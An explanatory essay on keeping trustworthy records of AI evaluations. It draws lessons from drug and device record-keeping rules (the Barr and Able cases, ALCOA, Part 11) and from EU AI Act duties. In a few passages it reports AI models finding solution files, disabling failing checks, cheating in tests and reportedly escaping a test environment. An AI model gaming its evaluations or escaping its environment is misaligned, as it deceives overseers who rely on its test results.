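# Trustworthy records of AI development and evaluation: write-once storage, provenance and chain of custody

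## What makes a development record usable as evidence

A development record is data that an AI developer keeps as evidence of something it did while building or testing a model, together with the metadata needed to understand that data. The international standard *Information and documentation — Records management* (ISO, 2016) distinguishes records from an organisation's other information in the same way, by their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata. A file of numbers becomes a record once a reader can find out what the numbers measure, who produced them and when.

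The AI records that matter most to outsiders are records of testing. When a company publishes a test result for a model, customers, auditors and governments must decide how far to believe it, often based on files that the company itself created and stored. Consistent practices for such tests "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

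Suppose a developer announces, "Our model complied with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 2.0%." This is an evaluation claim, a statement about a model that rests on one or more evaluation runs. An evaluation run is one execution of a defined test on one system version, even if it crashed or someone stopped it before it finished. The system version is the exact system under test: the model weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the tools, the safeguards and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

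### From the raw material to the published number

The run behind the one-line announcement leaves a much longer record, and a choice or fault at any point in the run can change the reported percentage.

| Material | In the invented run | What could move the 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,000 harmful requests | Milder requests |
| Prompts | Each request as the model received it, with the system prompt | An extra instruction to be cautious |
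| Outputs | 1,000 replies | A length limit that cuts replies off before the harmful part |
| Grader decisions | 1,000 verdicts of "complied" or "refused" | A lenient grader |
| Code | The program that sends requests and counts verdicts | A bug that counts errors as refusals |
| Settings | Model name, sampling settings, number of attempts | One attempt per request instead of ten |
| Logs | Time-stamped events, errors and restarts | Reruns of selected items |
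| Summary | "20 of 1,000, or 2.0%" | The choice of which run to publish |

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes most of this into one log file per task. UK AISI's reference page for the format, *inspect_ai.log*, lists the fields. The file holds each test item's input, conversation, output and scores, along with any error that halted the item. The header holds the task version, dataset, settings, software package versions and the commit, which identifies a saved state of the source code. A "dirty" flag beside the commit means that the code directory had changes not saved in that commit, so the commit may not fully identify the code that ran.

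Even a log this detailed has gaps. It identifies the model only by name. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed.

Developers also have to decide what counts as "complied". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a scanner, here a language model that reads transcripts and looks for refusals. It gives a yes-or-no answer and also classifies refusal as none, partial or complete. In the paper's sample output, an agent refuses at one message and continues with the task a few messages later, and the scanner labels this a partial refusal. A developer who uses the yes-or-no answer would count that transcript as a refusal, but someone who cares whether the harmful work got done would not. If 30 of the 980 supposed refusals in the invented run were like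 this, the compliance rate would be 2.0% by the first count and 5.0% by the second.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats summary statistics as insufficient on their own in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model being tested and of any language model used to grade it. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, commit and settings, without which the logs may mean little to a later reader. The guidance covers capability tests and not refusal tests, but this advice applies equally to both.

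### Summaries, and claims that nobody can check

A model card is a developer's summary of a model and its test results. Readers can't use even an accurate card to check those results, because a percentage doesn't let them recount, for example, the 1,000 verdicts it was calculated from.

Published evaluation results seldom include all the basic settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined roughly 102,000 results and found at least one of these settings missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party gave these settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in 0.0%. For 98.2% of pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any result.

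These figures measure how much a reader can check, not how much is wrong. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which the language model LLaMA 65B was reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put the questions to a model and score its answers. Neither number was fabricated, but a reader who saw only one of them, without the name of the harness, could not have known what it meant.

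Suppose an auditor asks the invented developer for its outputs and learns that somebody deleted them. The audit report should call the 2.0% claim unsupported, not false, since the model may have complied with exactly 20 requests. If the developer had instead kept everything and the auditor had counted 50 harmful replies, the developer's own records would show that the claim was false. So if penalties attach only to false claims, a developer with something to hide does better by keeping poor records.

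### Five properties

*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence ledger, describes a reviewer who starts from one conclusion and wants to see the evidence for it, in order, and to be assured that nobody changed the record. Supporting a claim about an AI model takes somewhat more than this. It helps to consider a record's integrity, authenticity, completeness, traceability to a system version, and truth separately, because a record can lack any one of these and still have the other four.

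*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the record since its creation. Suppose the grader marks 21 replies as compliance, and an engineer notices that one is plainly a refusal, overwrites the verdict and leaves no note. The engineer acted in good faith and the new count of 20 is correct, but the file no longer contains what the run produced. An outsider cannot distinguish this correction from an edit that reduced the count from 50 to 20.

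*Authenticity* concerns origin. Under ISO's definition, the keeper of an authentic record can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the purported author created it at the purported time. Authenticity is the only property that fails if the developer's own staff run a test, log every reply correctly, and then enter an outside laboratory as the evaluator. Readers will wrongly give the record the weight of an independent test.

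*Completeness* means that the developer has left nothing out. Suppose a developer ran the same test three times, found 46, 31 and 20 compliant replies, and handed over only the last run's log. That log is genuine and accurate, but the record is incomplete. Such omissions are hard to catch because a missing run may leave no trace in the other files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to note which settings they tried and discarded, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor could compare these notes with the files received.

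*Traceability to a system version* means that a result can be tied to the version of the system that was tested. The invented log might identify the model as "assistant-latest", a label that the developer pointed at new weights twice in the same month. Although every reply in the log is real, nobody can establish which weights produced it or whether customers now use the same ones. Identifying the weights is not enough either, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to the International Network's guidance. The general remedy is provenance metadata, which identifies who or what produced a record, when, from which inputs and with which software.

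*Truth* is the hardest to secure. Suppose the grader misclassifies 30 harmful replies as refusals because they open with an apology. The log contains the grader's verdicts unaltered, from the right author, for the right version, with every run included, but it still understates the rate of harmful replies, which is actually 5.0%.

Graders are only one source of such errors. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI tools on transcripts to find cases where models had cheated in the center's own tests. A score that nobody has altered can also be too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of a customer-service test called τ-Bench Airline and concluded that its results had understated by nearly 50% how reliably an agent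 could perform. Both findings came from reading logs, and checking whether the files had changed would not have produced them.

Other fields divide these properties differently, and sometimes use the same word to mean different things. ISO's "reliability" means that a reader can trust the contents as full and accurate, which combines completeness with truth. Saglik, a lecturer at Bursa Uludag University who follows definitions from the InterPARES research project on electronic records, treats integrity as part of authenticity. According to *Forget-me-block* (2020), archival science considers an unsigned land sale contract incomplete and therefore unreliable. Drug inspectors have their own list, ALCOA. Separating the five properties is useful in AI testing because each requires a different kind of work. For example, protected storage doesn't help identify a model, and signing a record doesn't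 correct a faulty grader.

### What immutability secures

WORM ("write once, read many") storage, the usual example of "immutable" record-keeping, prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until its retention period ends. The retention period is the time for which the owner must keep the record. Vendors and policy documents often present immutable records as the answer to doubts about evidence, but WORM storage secures only one of the five properties, integrity, and only from the moment the record enters the store. If the invented developer runs its test on Monday and moves the log into WORM storage on Friday, the storage does not protect against anything that happened in between. It will also preserve any false verdict already in the log.

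Lemieux (2016), in *Trusting records*, assessed a proposal to use blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite, for a land registry. She similarly concluded that the technology could address the integrity of information but did not guarantee that the information was reliable to begin with. The same applies to the audit trails that the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes as "comprehensive, immutable records" of decisions, experiments and changes. A developer can buy immutable storage from a supplier, but the records will be comprehensive only if staff and software capture every run as it happens. For this reason, ISO recommends that records be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, by people with direct knowledge or by systems in routine use.

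Immutable records can still be corrected. The public repository that Batzner and colleagues maintain never alters a record after accepting it. Contributors handle errors by filing explicit corrections and retractions, and both LLaMA scores remain on file. The engineer who spotted the misgraded reply could likewise add a dated correction beside the original verdict.

### Preventing a change and detecting one

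WORM storage blocks the engineer's attempt to overwrite the verdict. Other methods allow the overwrite but make it detectable afterwards. The simplest uses a digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. An auditor who received the digest on the day of the run can recompute it from the stored file a year later and compare the two. A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a list of entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log of this type, so that any later deletion or modification is detectable.

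Preventing changes to a record works only as well as the controls on whoever administers the storage. Detecting a change can show that the original is gone, but can't restore it. Detection also requires a reference copy of the digest outside the developer's control, because someone who can replace both the file and its digest can make them match.

Ordinary evaluation software may provide neither. Inspect does offer an audit trail, a time-stamped list of changes and who made them. Its score-editing function keeps the original score, the new one, the author of the change and the reason. This is useful among colleagues, but the author's name is whatever text the editor types in. UK AISI's documentation also shows how to load a log, edit it and write it back to the same place, so an editor can bypass the trail.

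*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. The protocol's current release produces unsigned reports that any party in the chain could edit. The planned fix combines digests with attestations, signed statements that a named process ran on named inputs and gave a named output. An outside evaluator could then confirm that a published result came from the stated agent revision, which the paper describes as the minimum for independent auditing.

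### Who relies on the records, and who might alter them

A company's own reviewers use test records to decide whether a model is ready for release, and they can ask the colleague who ran a test if its log is unclear. Outside auditors have less information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and argues that public information rarely provides enough detail for it. Readers of published results often cannot tell the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

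Regulators and courts may need a development record years after it was made, when the staff have left and the model is out of service. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a crash involving a self-driving car, where investigators need to know which model version the car was running and what testing had validated its safety. By then, where the files have been matters as much as what they contain. A chain of custody documents this with a continuous account of who held a record, when, and what they did to it. A legal hold, an order to preserve records beyond their normal retention period because of a dispute or investigation, prevents the files from being deleted in the meantime.

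The party that holds the records usually has the most to gain from a good result. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in companies that pursue speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are safe to release, and mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. If the invented developer had promised to hold back any model above 2.5%, a few changed verdicts could determine whether a model launched. An outside evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer has a similar but weaker motive. Most changes, though, probably have ordinary causes, such as rerunning a test after a crash, regrading after a bug fix or clearing a full disk. An honest developer who overwrote a log for one of these reasons can no more produce the original than a dishonest one can.

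The system under test can also interfere. The International Network's guidance lists models that found solution files left in the test environment or disabled checks they were failing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that can escape its test environment may also be able to reach the log of its own run, so the developer should store that log where the model cannot write to it.

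## Record-keeping rules for drugs and medical devices

Drug manufacturers have kept test records for sceptical outsiders for much longer than AI developers have. In the United States, a manufacturer must test each batch of a drug before selling it, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later examine the test records under rules called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). A drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug. A drug company has less to gain from poor records than an AI developer does, because a missing record can itself be a violation.

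### The Barr ruling and testing into compliance

In 1978, FDA defined raw data in its rules for laboratories that run safety studies without human subjects. The definition, quoted in Woollen's *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* (2010), covers worksheets, notes and other records that result from original observations, and exact copies of them. In 1993, a judge had to decide what a company may do when its raw data contain a failure.

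FDA inspectors criticised testing at Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, in 1989, 1991 and 1992. The government sued, and Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey gave his opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* in February 1993. FDA argued that a batch fails whenever a single test result falls outside the permitted range and the company cannot show that the result was invalid. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the first result. When Barr's laboratory could not explain a bad result, two more analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results also passed.

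Wolin rejected both positions. He called FDA's rule "extreme", since one bad tablet in a million would condemn a batch, but he held that two passes out of three could not cancel an unexplained failure. A company must first investigate the failure by having the analyst and a supervisor check the notebook, calculations and instrument, and record each step. If they find a laboratory error, a limited retest replaces the bad result. If they find no error, the company must retest more extensively, up to a stopping point it fixed in advance, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory. An FDA inspector testified that five passes out of six would not be enough to dismiss a failure, but seven out of eight might be.

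In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8% of the labelled codeine, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. Judge Wolin ordered a recall because Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative and the product had a history of uneven mixing. He did not order a recall for a batch of another drug that had also failed and later passed, because Barr had investigated each failure thoroughly and considered all the data before releasing it.

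Repeating a test until it passes and reporting only the pass is an abuse that inspectors call "testing into compliance". It works because results vary from run to run. The invented AI developer promised to hold back any model that complies with more than 2.5% of harmful requests. If a model's true rate is 3%, one run on 1,000 freshly drawn requests still has about a 20% chance of scoring 2.5% or lower. Over five such runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

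The opinion also covered less obvious ways that a failing result can be lost, such as averaging. If the permitted range is 90 to 110, results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which is within the range even though two of the three are too low. A study of past batches must include every batch from the chosen period, and the company must explain any gap. Barr had submitted studies of its testing methods without the raw data, so the government could not evaluate them. Wolin told the company to hand over the data. He also ruled out recording results on scrap paper, even if someone later copied them into a notebook.

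Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its processes for making them were reliable, and to recall 12 of the 15 batches FDA had listed. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, a later consent order required Barr to report failing results on reintroduced products to FDA for two years, including failures it could not explain. FDA also incorporated the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Under the guide, inspectors should compare a laboratory's raw data with the data the company filed in its application.

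### Able Laboratories

The case of Able Laboratories, another generic drug manufacturer, shows why that comparison has to include the computer files. Between May and July 2005, inspectors at its New Jersey site found passing results in the notebooks and binders, while the failing results they had replaced were still in the electronic files of the system that ran the laboratory's instruments (FDA, 2005). One batch of nitroglycerin tablets, a heart medicine, had measured 75.8% of its labelled strength, but Able reported 101.5%.

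The inspectors also worked out how staff had made the substitutions. Analysts changed a sample's recorded weight or the signal-processing method until the calculation gave a passing result. For one painkiller, someone cut and pasted the headers of chromatograms, which are traces showing how much of a substance is present, so that the tests would appear to a reviewer to be in sequence. The software kept an audit trail, but the quality department did not review it. The laboratory notebook numbers had large gaps that the issue log did not account for.

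In March 2004 Able also asked FDA for permission to stop testing whether the powder for that painkiller was evenly mixed. Its supporting data left out failing results from 12 batches, including a powder sample with 238.5% of the intended amount of one ingredient. FDA granted the request six months later.

In another case, a batch record from 2001 had a misprinted range for tablet thickness, which someone had corrected by hand. A separate data sheet for the same batch listed thicknesses for 60 tablets, all within the misprinted range. But in 2005 somebody measured tablets that Able had kept from the batch, and they fitted the corrected range. If an AI developer keeps the exact weights of a model it has tested, an auditor can likewise compare the test record with the model itself.

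Criminal convictions followed the inspectors' observations, which are not themselves a final finding by FDA. FDA barred three of Able's quality staff from the industry for five years after they pleaded guilty to conspiracy (Federal Register, 2012). One was Shashikant Shah, a vice president who supervised as many as 100 people. He had directed chemists to put false entries in their notebooks to support an application for a lithium product, which FDA approved in 2003. Six members of the quality department had pleaded guilty by August 2007 (Pink Sheet, *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings*, 2007). Able recalled all 3,184 batches of its products. Its share price fell 75% in one day, according to the US securities regulator's complaint against Shah (SEC, 2007). Able filed for bankruptcy two months later.

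Chromatography Online's *How Able Are You?* attributes a laboratory's record-keeping failures to fraud, poor training, lax procedures and a hybrid system that kept signed paper results alongside electronic records. A reviewer who reads only the signed paper can miss a failure that is still on the computer. AI developers create a similar risk when they export scores from an evaluation log to a spreadsheet and circulate only the spreadsheet.

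### ALCOA, term by term

Drug inspectors want records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which they abbreviate as ALCOA. Stan Woollen coined the acronym at FDA in the early 1990s. He says he chose it as a memory aid for his speeches because the aluminium company's name was easy to remember. He takes no credit for the five ideas and finds nearly all of them in a single paragraph of the 1978 laboratory rules, which requires staff to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and to sign and date each entry.

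Others later added complete, consistent, enduring and available (ALCOA+), and then traceable (ALCOA++).

| Term | In a drug laboratory | In an evaluation run |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The analyst signs each entry and labels each specimen with its study | The log identifies who or what started the run, and the system version |
| Legible | A correction leaves the first entry readable | A new verdict sits beside the old one, in a format that outsiders can open |
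| Contemporaneous | The analyst writes down a weight while the sample is on the balance | The test program saves each reply as it arrives |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the balance's own printout or a certified copy | The developer keeps the replies themselves as well as the verdicts |
| Accurate | The report matches the raw data, and the analyst followed the protocol | A recount gives the published figure, and the verdicts fit the replies |
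| Complete | Failed and abandoned tests stay in the file | Crashed and abandoned runs stay in the file |
| Consistent | Dates and times follow the order of the work | Times, item counts and software versions agree across files |
| Enduring | Results go into a bound notebook, never on scrap paper | Logs leave the rented machine before the provider wipes it |
| Available | An inspector can see the record throughout its retention period | An auditor can still open the log after the model's retirement |
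| Traceable | A reader can follow a reported result back to the sample and instrument | A reader can follow a percentage back to the replies, grader and code |

The original five terms describe a single entry well but do not protect against missing entries. If a laboratory tests a sample six times and files only the sixth result, that result can still be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. "Complete" requires the laboratory to keep all six results, so it is the term most directly relevant to testing into compliance.

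Woollen ties "accurate" to two checks, that the final report reflects the raw data and that the study followed its protocol. A study with a faulty method can pass both. Chemists can check an instrument by running a reference sample of known strength through it, but no such standard exists for what counts as complying with a harmful request. The nearest equivalent is a set of replies that several people have graded by hand. The developer can run these through its automatic grader to see how often the verdicts agree.

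FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data, which is broader than keeping records unaltered.

### Part 11 on audit trails, access and signatures

An electronic record can be corrected without leaving the crossing-out that a correction leaves on paper. Part 11 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in force since August 1997, sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures.

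eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* sets out the main conditions. The computer must generate a time-stamped audit trail that logs, independently of the operator, every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Only authorised people may use the system, and it must check a person's authority before letting them sign or alter anything. A written policy must hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures.

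Other sections of Part 11 require a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. An evaluation log that says "approved by J. Smith" in a text field meets none of the security conditions. Inspect's editing history, which an editor can bypass, would also fall short if used alone. Unlike the securities rules on write-once storage, Part 11 doesn't require a particular kind of storage.

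### FDA's 2018 guidance in the laboratory

The 2018 guidance applies these ideas to everyday laboratory work. It is not binding, but it cites regulations that are. It begins with metadata. The number 23 means nothing without a unit such as "mg", and a full record would also include the time the data were acquired, the instrument and the user name. Similarly, the hypothetical developer's figure of 2.0% means nothing without the settings used to produce it.

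Able had an audit trail that nobody read. Under the guidance, the people who review a record should review its audit trail at the same time, much as they would look at cross-outs on paper. Where the regulations require a review of the data before a batch goes on sale, the audit trail needs review before then too. The equivalent for an AI developer is to review changes to verdicts and settings before publishing a score, while there is still time to stop a bad release.

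When six people share the login "lab", the audit trail can show that "lab" changed a result but not which person did it. FDA accepts shared accounts only for viewing data. It also recommends that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, not be responsible for the content of the records. In an AI company, the engineers who run a test often also control the server that stores its logs, and separating those roles would take little effort.

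The rules on unfinished work apply almost word for word to AI evaluations. A chromatography system tests a sample by injecting a little of it into the instrument. The laboratory should save the data after each injection instead of waiting for the whole set, and the audit trail should capture aborted injections, which staff then have to investigate and justify. An FDA warning letter quoted on Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter* describes a run that was aborted on 11 January 2006 after an analyst noticed that the first two capsules had failed. The audit trail did not show this, and the analyst neither printed the results nor wrote them in the notebook. A person watching an AI evaluation could likewise stop it when the first few replies look bad and leave no record of them.

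Some laboratories have also disguised real tests as preparation. Before testing a drug, an analyst injects a standard solution to check that the instrument works. These laboratories injected the actual product at this stage, saw whether it would pass, and treated the result as an equipment check. FDA considers this a violation when it is used to hide "testing into compliance", which means repeating tests until the product passes. An AI team could similarly run the real test questions and label the run "debugging", so whether a log is kept should not depend on the run's label.

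Even a result that the company has good grounds to reject stays in the file, with the investigation that justified rejecting it. To make omissions visible, the guidance suggests bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered blank forms that someone counts back in at the end. An evaluation system can easily do the same by having a server outside the test team's control issue a serial number before each run starts. A missing run then leaves a gap in the numbers, and the developer has to account for it. Such gaps, which also appeared in Able's notebook log, help only if somebody checks for them.

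The guidance also distinguishes static records, such as printouts, from dynamic records, which users can reprocess. For some instruments, a printout can leave out a contaminant that the full file would show, so it cannot replace the original. A PDF of evaluation results has the same weakness, since an auditor cannot apply a different grader to it.

### Medical devices and the design history file

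Drug records mostly describe batches made to a fixed formula. An AI model is more like a medical device such as an infusion pump, whose manufacturer keeps revising its software. Device rules therefore also require a record of how the device was designed. FDA's Quality System Regulation of 1996 called this record the design history file. It had to contain or refer to the records showing that the company developed the device according to its approved plan.

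Suppose a pump must sound an alarm within five seconds if its tube is blocked. That requirement is a design input, and the alarm circuit and its code are design outputs. Verification tests whether the outputs meet the input, for example by blocking the tube 50 times and timing the alarm. Validation tests whether the finished pump meets its users' needs, using early production units or their equivalents. For both kinds of test, the file had to identify the design, the method, the date and the people who did the testing. If an engineer later changed the alarm code, the company had to verify or validate the change and approve it before putting it into use.

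Manufacturers usually connect these records in a table called a traceability matrix. One row might link the alarm requirement to test 40, its result, software version 2.3 and that version's release. An empty test cell means that nobody has tested the requirement. If the company releases version 2.4, the row shows that the evidence belongs to 2.3, and someone must repeat the test or explain why the change does not affect it. An AI developer could build a similar row linking the requirement "does not help a user make a nerve agent" to the evaluation run that tested it, the system version in that run and the version that customers received. Many disputes about AI results concern differences between the tested and released versions, because a developer may add a safeguard or replace the weights between the test and the release.

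On 2 February 2026 FDA replaced most of this regulation with a new one that adopts ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The new regulation no longer uses the term "design history file", but ISO's "design and development file" serves a similar purpose. The standard is more explicit about traceability and requires a company to document how it traces design outputs back to inputs.

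A bigger change is that the new regulation no longer exempts reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from routine inspection. The old one exempted them so that companies would be frank. The drug rules in the Barr case were looser still. Wolin found that nothing in them stopped the company from destroying the minutes of its management quality reviews. AI developers face the same choice about whether to let inspectors see their internal safety reviews. Outsiders would learn a great deal from these reviews, but staff may write less in them if they expect an inspector to read them.

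### The European drafts of July 2025

In July 2025 European regulators published drafts of three parts of their manufacturing guide: Chapter 4 on documentation, Annex 11 on computer systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. The Chapter 4 draft defines all ten ALCOA++ terms. PharmTech (2025) expected Chapter 4 and Annex 11 to widen documentation requirements and demand closer oversight of digital systems.

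The drafts have moved slowly. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported from an April conference that all three drafts had drawn many comments. Ireland's medicines regulator still listed Chapter 4 and Annex 11 as drafts on 26 May (HPRA, 2026). According to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, the inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028 includes further work on Annexes 11 and 22 and sets most deadlines in the wider revision for the end of 2028.

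Annex 22 covers AI used in making medicines, such as a model that checks photographs for cracked tablets. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* lists its main requirements, which include a clear definition of the model's intended use, suitable performance measures, control of changes, and human review where necessary.

Its rules on test data are the strictest, and the most useful to evaluators of any AI system. Test data must represent the full range of conditions in which the company will use the model, and the company must verify that the reference answers are correct, for instance by having several experts label the data independently. Nobody may use the test data for training. If the company sets test data aside from a larger pool, the people who build the model must never have had access to the test data, and an audit trail must log every access and change. The company should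 also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times.

That last record guards against a slower form of testing into compliance. A team that adjusts its model after each of 30 attempts on the same questions may end up with a model that does well on those questions and few others, even if no one trained it on them. A reader who knows that the published score came from the 30th attempt can discount it. The draft also requires an approved test plan before testing begins, and a justification if the company departs from the plan or leaves out any test data.

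The draft applies only to the AI models that are easiest to test, those that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would bar large language models from critical manufacturing tasks. Its rules therefore mostly exclude the kind of system that AI companies now find hardest to document.

### The paperwork objection

Companies have long complained that rules like these create paperwork without improving safety, and in 2003 FDA partly agreed. FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) lists three concerns about how people were interpreting Part 11: that these interpretations would restrict the electronic technology the rule was meant to encourage, cost far more than expected, and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. FDA withdrew a set of draft guidance documents and announced that it would interpret the rule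 narrowly. It also said it would stop enforcing Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, and would not enforce the rule against most systems that predated it.

FDA relaxed enforcement of only some rules. It continued to enforce limits on access, authority checks and the rules on signatures. The older duties to keep complete laboratory records and preserve original entries also still applied, whatever the medium. A company could now decide where it needed an audit trail, based on a documented risk assessment. FDA described audit trails as particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in normal operation.

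Able's history supports part of the objection. The company had written procedures for investigating failed tests, limiting retests and issuing notebooks, but its staff ignored them. More procedures would probably have changed little. The fraud was exposed by data that the instruments' software had saved automatically, with no effort from the analysts. The case therefore favours automatic capture and real review over forms that people fill in, but it doesn't support keeping fewer raw records.

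### What transfers poorly to AI systems

Several of these practices depend on features of drug manufacturing that AI development lacks. A drug laboratory cannot freely choose the limits it compares its results with, because they come from an official compendium or an approved application. An AI developer often writes both the test and the pass mark, and may revise them when a new model appears. Even a perfect record of a pass then means little unless it also shows that the developer fixed the pass mark and the number of runs before seeing any results.

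The rules on retesting also fit AI evaluation badly. Two assays of the same well-mixed sample estimate one true strength, so a large disagreement suggests a mistake. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, and the test should measure that variation. If a model refuses 49 times and gives dangerous instructions on the fiftieth, the odd result may be the most important one in the log. An evaluator who looked for anomalies the way a drug laboratory does could dismiss it as an error.

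FDA expects a company to validate each computer workflow for its intended use. This is reasonable for software that changes twice a year, but evaluation code may change several times a day. As a lighter substitute, an AI developer could save the exact code with every run and rerun a small set of cases with known answers after each change. Review by a second person is also difficult, since one test of an AI agent can produce more text than a reviewer could read in a week. FDA lets companies set the frequency of some audit-trail reviews according to risk. An AI developer could likewise have people read every changed verdict, every aborted run and a random sample of the rest.

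Runs are harder to attribute when software launches them. Part 11 treats each signature as an individual's, but an automated pipeline or an AI agent may launch hundreds of runs overnight under one service account, which is effectively a shared login. The record would need to identify the agent, its instructions and the person who authorised it.

Device rules and Annex 22 both start from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses. The developer can use a traceability matrix to link the nerve-agent requirement to a test and a version, and an auditor can check that row. However, the matrix shows gaps only for requirements somebody wrote down, so it cannot reveal a danger nobody at the company thought of.

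## Which records AI law requires developers to keep

A drug company may break the law just by losing a test record, but most AI developers face no comparable rule. California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but neither law currently requires developers to keep their test logs. The European Union (EU) requires more, but its most detailed record-keeping duties do not start until December 2027.

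### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

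These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, instead of August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the law's most consequential change. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one reason for the amendments was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

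Suppose a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants on 1 March 2028. Under Article 11, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the company must first draw up technical documentation showing that the system complies. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the testing procedures, data and metrics, along with test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

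Under Article 18, the company must keep this documentation until 1 March 2038, ten years after the system went on the market. The same period applies to the documentation of its quality management system, which must include written procedures for testing and record-keeping. Each EU country must decide how the documents will stay available if a provider goes bankrupt within the ten years.

The company must keep the documentation up to date, but neither article expressly requires it to keep earlier versions. If it retests the software in 2030 and replaces the old report, someone investigating a rejection from 2029 may be unable to find out how well the version in use at the time performed. A careful provider would keep both reports.

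The Act also requires "logs", meaning records of a system in use rather than of evaluation runs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and major modifications and monitor how the system operates. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

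Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19). Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have the same duty (Article 26). If a job applicant complains after a year, the employer might therefore have lawfully deleted the log.

Article 21 lets national authorities demand, by reasoned request, the logs and any documentation they need to establish compliance. They must keep what they receive confidential. The article does not give customers, journalists or researchers a right to demand these records.

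### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The language model behind a chatbot is usually a general-purpose model, and the AI Act has separate rules for such models. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

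The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance. Developers that sign it are called Signatories, and those that don't must show compliance by other means. Even for Signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

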